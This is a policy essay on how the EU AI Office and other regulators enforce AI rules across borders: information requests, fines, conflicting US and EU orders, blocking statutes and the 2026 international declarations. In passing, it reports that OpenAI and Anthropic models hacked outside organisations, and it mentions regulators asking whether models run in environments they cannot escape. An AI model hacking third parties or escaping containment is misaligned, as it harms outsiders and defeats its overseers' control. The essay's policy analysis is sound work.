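The AI Office got its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Article 91 of the AI Act lets it demand documents and other information. If the answers are not enough, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model. It can appoint outside experts to do this and require access to the model, including through a programming interface or the source code. Article 93 lets it seek changes to a model or its withdrawal.

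Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Refusing an information request is itself punishable (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*), as are giving misleading answers and refusing access to the model. A developer therefore can't safely wait for the Office to prove that its model is dangerous before cooperating.

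The Office has few people for this. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in late July and will have to judge models from companies with thousands of employees, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Outside experts can help, and so can the three new reporting channels 高 describes for complaints from the public, complaints from companies that build on a model, and tips from whistleblowers. The whistleblower channel may matter most when the developer is foreign, because the developer's staff will usually have the evidence of a hidden incident.

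The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that supervision had been very cooperative until then, but that the Office now expected providers to have their documents ready and a representative appointed. Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Mätzler's firm represents model providers in the EU, so he has seen the process from the companies' side but also has an interest in telling them they need a representative.

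Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, but she didn't name the recipients (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). In October she said they had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. Constantin reports that the topics she listed included outside evaluation, how companies monitor the use of their models, and whether they run models in environments the models can't escape. Euronews reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both received requests after their models hacked outside organisations.

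So far the requests have produced answers and more questions. As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have announced a fine, a finding of breach or a compulsory evaluation. Three months is a short time for an investigation of this kind, so the lack of an announcement is weak evidence about whether the powers work. An open refusal would be a much better test, but no developer appears to have refused a request openly.

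If one did refuse, the Commission could enforce a fine against the company's assets anywhere in the EU, but it would face the same obstacles as Greece if the assets were all in the United States or China. The duty to appoint a representative would not solve this, because Article 54 requires a representative that has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act to give up the role and tell the AI Office why, which would leave a determined offender with no representative in the EU.

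National authorities are further behind. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight EU countries had told the Commission which office would be their contact point for supervising AI systems, according to a European Parliament briefing that 高 cites. A French hospital with a faulty triage tool would depend on one of these authorities.

### Which kinds of leverage worked?

Each of these four cases is well known because a regulator acted publicly or because the company defied one. A developer that quietly fixes a problem after a phone call doesn't make the news, so the cases probably make defiance look more common than it is. Each case also involves several pressures at once, so it is hard to tell which one mattered.

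With that caution, restricting access to a market has the best record of getting companies to comply. OpenAI complied in four weeks, and DeepSeek did so in South Korea in about ten. Both companies wanted more users and could satisfy the regulator without giving up their main product. Clearview wasn't selling in the EU, so exclusion didn't threaten it, and it says that deleting data could destroy its business. A company may leave a market rather than meet a very expensive demand.

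Local assets help a regulator less than they appear to, at least in the short term. Experts told Solomon that EU enforcement works against companies with a real presence there, such as Google, Amazon and Meta. But Ireland's data-protection authority, which supervises many of these companies, has imposed about €4.5 billion in fines and collected barely €20 million, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). Irish fines become payable only after a court confirms them, and companies can appeal. In March 2026 a court in Luxembourg annulled a €746 million fine on Amazon because the regulator hadn't assessed whether the company was negligent, even though the court agreed that Amazon had broken the GDPR. Assets within a regulator's reach make it likely that a company will eventually pay a fine that survives in court, but they don't make the company fix the problem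 quickly.

A representative mostly helps with communication. Clearview's lack of one delayed the Greek and Italian cases before they reached the question of payment. DeepSeek named one in South Korea and settled quickly, but a company that appoints a representative has usually already decided to cooperate, so the appointment may not be what leads it to settle.

Intermediaries such as app stores and cloud hosts can act against a company that ignores a regulator, but their effect depends on whether users can reach the model another way. App stores slowed the spread of DeepSeek's app but did not affect access to its website. A cloud host could do more against a model that runs only on its servers.

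These measures work better for getting a model changed or blocked than for getting incidents reported. A regulator can check whether ChatGPT is available in Italy or whether Grok still undresses people in images. It can't easily detect an incident that a company has kept to itself, so it may never know there was a reporting duty to enforce.

The French authorities could fairly easily put pressure on the developer of the hospital's model, because it sells in the EU, should have a representative there, and depends on a host with a data centre in Frankfurt. If the hospital had instead downloaded an open-weight model from a developer with no European business, the authorities would have little hope of making that developer correct the model.

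## What happens when two countries' orders conflict?

The company usually obeys the government that can hurt it more, or stops offering the model in one of the two countries. No treaty or international court ranks orders about AI models. National courts have some ways to deal with such conflicts, but developed them for lawsuits, which move much more slowly than export orders.

### Different rules and true conflicts

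Two countries' orders conflict only when obeying one means breaking the other. Most differences between countries' rules add to a developer's costs but do not force it to break a law. New York will require some incidents to be reported within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days, so a developer can comply with both by reporting to each state within 72 hours.

The US Supreme Court defined conflict between laws narrowly in *Hartford Fire Insurance v. California* (1993). London reinsurers, accused of fixing the terms of insurance sold in America, argued that British law allowed their conduct. The Court found no conflict because British law did not require that conduct, so the reinsurers could have obeyed both countries' laws. Four dissenting justices thought that two laws conflict whenever they would lead to different outcomes in a case. On the majority's view, a country that merely permits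 an AI model has little ground to object when another country restricts it.

Following the stricter rule everywhere is not always safe. In August 2025 Andrew Ferguson, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, wrote to more than a dozen technology companies, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google's parent. He warned that censoring Americans or weakening their security to satisfy foreign laws could violate US consumer-protection law. He was writing about online speech and encryption, but a developer that tightened its model's filters worldwide to satisfy the EU's AI Office might face a similar complaint.

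### An evaluation that the home state forbids

Suppose the AI Office wants to evaluate the hospital's model, and Washington has put that model under a letter like the one of June 2026. The Commission can fine the developer for refusing access to the Office's evaluators, but the developer needs a US licence to give them access, even if they fly to San Francisco. If Washington refuses the licence, the developer has to disobey either Washington or the Commission.

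The severity of the conflict depends on what the Office asks for. Handing over weights or source code would clearly be an export, but answering an evaluator's prompts may not be. The Office could therefore reduce the conflict by requesting the least access it needs to answer its question.

The AI Office could also appoint American experts to do the work in the United States. If their report contained controlled technology, they would need a licence to send that part to Brussels. The simplest solution is for Washington to add the AI Office to a list of approved users, as it did with more than 100 organisations in June. But Washington may not want to do so if the two governments are already arguing about the model.

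### A patch that the developer may not send

In the second example, the Commission requires the developer to reduce the risk, and the developer has a corrected version that ranks chest pain more cautiously. But the US government has banned the export of the model. The ban probably covers safer versions too, even if no US official objected to the correction, so sending the new weights to Frankfurt would be a crime.

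This may not be a true conflict under the reasoning in *Hartford Fire*, because the developer can obey both governments. It can withdraw the faulty version from the EU market, which satisfies the Commission without exporting anything. The hospital, however, loses the tool and gets no replacement.

Leaving a market will resolve many apparent conflicts, but it leaves users worse off. A regulator that cares about patients should therefore look for a fix that can be made within its own country. The host's German staff could write a filter that flags any mention of chest pain, or the hospital could send patients who mention it straight to a nurse. These measures wouldn't repair the model, but either could be in place the same day.

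### Comity, blocking statutes and foreign compulsion

Comity is the practice of respecting another country's laws and court decisions without being strictly obliged to. Judges apply it case by case. In a US lawsuit over a plane crash in Iowa, two French manufacturers refused to hand over documents because a 1968 French statute, which OVHcloud also relied on in Canada, prohibited it. The US Supreme Court held in 1987 that American judges could order the documents anyway, but should first consider how important and specific the request is, whether the material is available another way, and what each country has at stake.

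American judges have usually ordered disclosure anyway, partly because France has seldom enforced the statute. In the best-known conviction, in 2007, a French court fined a French lawyer €10,000. A company that risks a small fine in France if it discloses the documents, and losing its lawsuit in America if it doesn't, will tend to hand them over.

The French law is a blocking statute, which forbids people to comply with certain foreign orders. The EU has had one since 1996. It prohibits EU companies from obeying listed US sanctions on Cuba and Iran and lets them sue for losses the sanctions cause. GDPR Article 48 has a similar purpose for personal data.

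After the United States restored sanctions on Iran in 2018, a subsidiary of Deutsche Telekom cancelled the phone and internet contracts of an Iranian bank in Hamburg. The group earned about half its revenue in the United States. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a company may cancel without giving reasons, but if the evidence suggests that it was obeying the listed sanctions, it has to prove otherwise. Because obeying the statute could ruin a company, the Court softened it by requiring judges to consider whether restoring the contract would harm the company disproportionately.

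The list does not include the export rules behind the June letter. If the Commission added them, the statute would bind the host's Frankfurt subsidiary but still not a developer in California. The subsidiary might then have to keep the model running while its American parent told it to switch the model off. That would protect the hospital for as long as the subsidiary could operate without its parent, but it would also create a true conflict inside one corporate group.

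A company caught between two orders can sometimes plead foreign compulsion, meaning that another government forced it to break the law. Chinese makers of vitamin C tried this when American buyers sued them for fixing prices. A jury awarded the buyers about $147 million in 2013, although China's government had told the court that Chinese law required the companies to coordinate. The US Supreme Court held in 2018 that judges should respect such a statement but need not treat it as conclusive. In 2021, after 16 years of litigation, an appeals court found that Chinese law had required the conduct and dismissed the case on grounds of comity.

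The AI Act has no express defence of this kind. The Commission can fine a model provider only for an intentional or negligent failure and must keep the fine proportionate, so a developer that had applied for a licence and been refused would have a good argument for a small fine or none. That argument would be much weaker if it had never applied. Even if the developer avoided a fine, the AI Office still wouldn't have seen the model and the hospital would still be without the patch.

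### Google in France and in Canada

Courts can avoid some conflicts by limiting their orders to their own territory. Two cases about Google's search results went opposite ways.

In May 2015 France's data-protection authority, the CNIL, told Google that when it removed links under the EU's "right to be forgotten", it had to remove them from every version of its search engine. Google removed them only from its EU versions, though it later offered to hide them from anyone searching inside the EU, whichever version they used. The CNIL fined it €100,000.

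The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, sided mostly with Google in *Google (Territorial scope of de-referencing)* (2019). It ruled that a search engine in principle has to remove links only from its versions for EU countries, but must also prevent, or at least seriously discourage, people in the EU from finding the links another way. The court noted that many other countries do not recognise a right to have links removed. An adviser to the court had warned that worldwide removal could start a "race to the bottom" in which other countries imposed their own limits on what Europeans could read.

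But the court did not rule out worldwide orders. *Google LLC v. Commission nationale de l’informatique et des libertés (CNIL)*, a 2020 case note in the *American Journal of International Law*, notes that EU law neither requires nor prohibits worldwide removal. A national authority can order it after weighing privacy against freedom of information. The CNIL immediately claimed that power, but in March 2020 France's highest administrative court cancelled the fine because no French law gave the CNIL that power.

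The Canadian case began when Equustek, a small technology company, accused its distributor Datalink of relabelling its product and stealing its trade secrets. Datalink ignored several court orders, left British Columbia and kept selling online from an unknown location. Google removed 345 of Datalink's web pages from its search results, but only on google.ca, and Datalink moved its material to new pages. A judge then ordered Google to remove Datalink's websites from its results worldwide.

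In *Google Inc. v. Equustek Solutions Inc* (2017), the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the order by seven votes to two. The majority said an order limited to Canada would fail because most of Datalink's customers could still find it. It called Google's worry about breaking other countries' laws "theoretical" and said Google could ask to have the order changed if it had evidence of a real conflict. The law firm BLG points out that this leaves Google to prove that the order breaks foreign law. The two dissenting judges thought the worldwide effect "could raise concerns regarding comity" but did not explore those concerns, according to McMillan's *The New Frontier of Jurisdiction*.

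Google went to a court in California, which blocked enforcement of the Canadian order in the United States. The court found that the order threatened free speech and undercut the legal immunity that American law gives online services, as Mondaq's *International Comity and the Internet Era* recounts. Google then asked the British Columbia court to change its order. In 2018 the judge refused because the American ruling did not forbid Google to remove the links. Google could obey both courts, so there was no true conflict.

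The Canadian judges probably found a worldwide order easier to justify because most countries prohibit selling goods based on stolen secrets. Countries disagree much more about whether people have a right to have old news about themselves hidden. A court might make the same distinction with AI models, since a worldwide order would be easier to justify against a model that helps people break into computers than against one that gives political answers the government dislikes.

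Both cases lasted years and ended with a judge deciding how far an order should go. Officials issued the June letter in an evening and withdrew it before any judge ruled. A court can consider comity only if someone sues while the order is still in force.

### Pressure from Washington

Governments also dispute rules before anyone issues an order. In February 2025 Donald Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs in response to foreign fines and digital rules that target American companies. In April the US mission to the EU wrote to the European Commission objecting to the draft Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The Commission published the finished code in July. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, and Meta refused.

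The threats became more specific. In August 2025, days after the US and EU promised in a trade deal to address "unjustified" digital trade barriers, Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries that kept digital taxes or rules he considered discriminatory. A Commission spokeswoman replied that the EU had a sovereign right to regulate economic activity in its territory. In November, Howard Lutnick, who would later sign the letter to Anthropic, said the EU should change its approach to digital rules if it wanted lower tariffs on steel and aluminium. Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition commissioner, called this blackmail.

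In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act. Later that month the US State Department imposed entry bans on a former EU commissioner, Thierry Breton, and four campaigners against online hate and disinformation. The Commission condemned the bans and said it would defend its right to make its own rules. In February 2026 the Republican majority on the House Judiciary Committee accused the Commission of pushing platforms to censor speech worldwide. The Commission dismissed the accusation as nonsense.

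American critics complain that these laws mostly hit American companies. The Commission answers that the laws apply to everyone who sells in the EU, and it has opened cases against Chinese-owned services such as TikTok and AliExpress. Both are right, because most of the largest companies in the market are American.

It is hard to tell how much the pressure has achieved. The EU postponed its high-risk rules in July 2026, but late technical standards gave it another reason to do so. It kept the August 2026 date for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models, which matter most to American developers. The pressure may have more effect on decisions not to act, which leave no public record. An official who wants to restrict an American model must now consider what might happen to steel exports.

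### Could regulators share reports and test results?

A single incident report that goes to several regulators would remove a lot of duplicated work, so companies have reason to like the idea. Regulators in the EU, the United States and Japan do something similar for medicines, accepting reports of drug side effects in a common electronic format. For AI, the 20 countries that first backed a Finnish and Norwegian appeal in September 2026 asked governments to develop shared reporting of serious safety incidents.

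A shared form works only if governments also agree on what to report. The laws define incidents differently, so a developer might send a regulator more than that regulator's law requires and give it evidence for a fine. A useful report on a jailbreak also explains how to repeat it, so each additional recipient increases the risk of a leak. The US government might treat some details as controlled technology. A short common notice that leaves out the sensitive details would avoid most of these problems. The developer could tell the Swiss authorities that the man from Geneva had been harmed without revealing how to attack the model.

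Mutual recognition of evaluations would go further. Since 2019 the EU and the US Food and Drug Administration have relied on each other's inspections of factories that make human medicines, while each still decides which medicines to approve. A similar arrangement would largely resolve the conflict in the first example above. An American laboratory could test the model, and the AI Office could use the results without having access to the weights.

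For this to work, one country has to be able to check another's tests. Martin and Kelly argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026) that limits on how companies develop and deploy frontier AI can be verified, reported and independently audited. Under the AI Act, testing bodies from countries that have an agreement with the EU can already assess high-risk systems, but the Act has no equivalent for general-purpose models.

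The main objection to sharing verdicts is that evaluators look for different things. The AI Office would learn little about discrimination or patient care from an American test for military misuse. A government might also go easy on its own leading company, and developers might choose the most lenient laboratory. Sharing test results therefore seems more realistic, and the AI Office could then ask for any missing tests.

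### Contracts and a domestic stack

Without waiting for governments to agree, the hospital can ask for a contract that requires the host and the developer to warn it of faults, updates and government orders, and to keep a tested version available. Hacker and colleagues suggest that states that buy AI systems could combine their demand to gain bargaining power. A group of European health services could get terms that a single hospital group would not be offered.

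Contracts fail when two countries' orders truly conflict, because no contract can oblige a company to commit a crime. Most suppliers also reserve the right to comply with the law, and a court order may forbid them to tell the customer about the order. Microsoft tried to go further in April 2025, promising European governments that it would contest orders to suspend its cloud services and keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland for European partners to use if it lost. The promise covers Microsoft's own code, not other companies' models. US export rules can also apply to American software abroad, so the partners might need a licence to use the backup. Contracts are most useful for ordinary problems, such as a model's retirement date falling at Christmas.

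Others want Europe to depend less on foreign suppliers. In November 2026 Nordic and Baltic ministers adopted a joint statement on digital sovereignty that addresses overreliance on a few providers, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). In Euronews' *America can switch off the world's AI* (2026), European Parliament member Sergey Lagodinsky wrote that Europe is becoming "a digital colony between two AI empires", but he called for a "smart strategy of cooperation" instead of isolation.

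A domestic stack would help in both examples. If the hospital licensed a private copy of a French model and ran it on a German-owned host, an American order to a Californian developer would not affect it. The French developer could send a patch to Frankfurt without a US licence. But the chips would still be American-designed, and a French developer with American customers would have its own reasons to comply with Washington. The greater drawback may be quality. If the best European model is worse at ranking chest pain, the hospital would accept more mistakes every day to guard against a shutdown that might never happen. Keeping a backup model that staff have tested but don't normally use would offer protection with fewer daily mistakes.

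### Giving each duty to whoever can meet it most cheaply

Curl and Rozenshtein think policy works best when lawmakers identify the harm precisely and target the actor best placed to prevent it. If countries followed this approach, the hospital would report injuries, the developer would correct the model, and the host would cut off access when an authority orders it. Each country would then have less reason to make the same demand of everyone who builds, hosts or uses the model, so fewer demands would conflict.

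Conflicting orders can suddenly change who can prevent a harm most easily. The developer can correct the model most easily until its government forbids it to send the correction, and then it can't do so at all. A law could require the host to withdraw the old version, or the hospital to restrict its use, if the developer could not deliver a correction within a set time, for whatever reason. Article 26 of the AI Act will work a little like this from December 2027, because a hospital's duty to suspend a risky system won't depend on whether anyone can repair it.

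### What the two declarations of 2026 require

Two recent declarations propose international cooperation. One is the Finnish and Norwegian appeal, published on 21 September as the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It asks UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds. This is more cautious than proposing a monitoring body, which is how the appeal is often described. Twenty-six countries had joined by 25 September, but neither the United States nor China had, according to Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026).

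The Paris Call followed on 9 November, at a meeting hosted by French president Emmanuel Macron. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six governments and ten companies as the Call's first signatories. A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments and nine companies. Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone had joined, and the Japanese developer Sakana AI was no longer listed. The companies that signed included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral.

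| | Finnish and Norwegian call | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting incidents | Governments should develop shared reporting | Signatories "recognize the value" of agreeing on categories and sharing timely information |
| Updating the model | Companies should test models before release; nothing on corrections | Signatories will comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise |
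| Shutting it down | Nothing specific; the new institution could convene states | Developers will build ways to shut down models "within their control", including in training and internal use |
| Penalty for breaking it | None | None |

Neither text legally binds anyone. The Paris Call is more specific. Its shutdown promise covers models that companies use only in-house, and the AI Act is unclear on those. Its passage on sharing information also covers early signs of serious harm, which would include some near misses that the Act's reporting duty leaves out. But developers promise to support outside evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and governments promise only to explore whether a mechanism for cooperation would help.

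*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French AI safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacks teeth. The declaration sets no shared limits on risk. Google and Meta did not sign it, and neither did the United States, although its treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. Public promises are still useful because they can give journalists, customers and perhaps consumer-protection agencies something to hold a company to, but a company that breaks a vague promise can usually argue that it kept it.

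The Paris Call also does not address conflicting orders. Its signatories commit to "strict compliance" with the standards of "competent national authorities", but it does not specify which authority is competent when a model is made in one country and used in another. If the Commission told a Californian signatory to send the patch and the US government told it not to, the developer could cite the Paris Call in support of either choice. The proposed institution could at least bring the two governments together to discuss the conflict, if the United States joined it.
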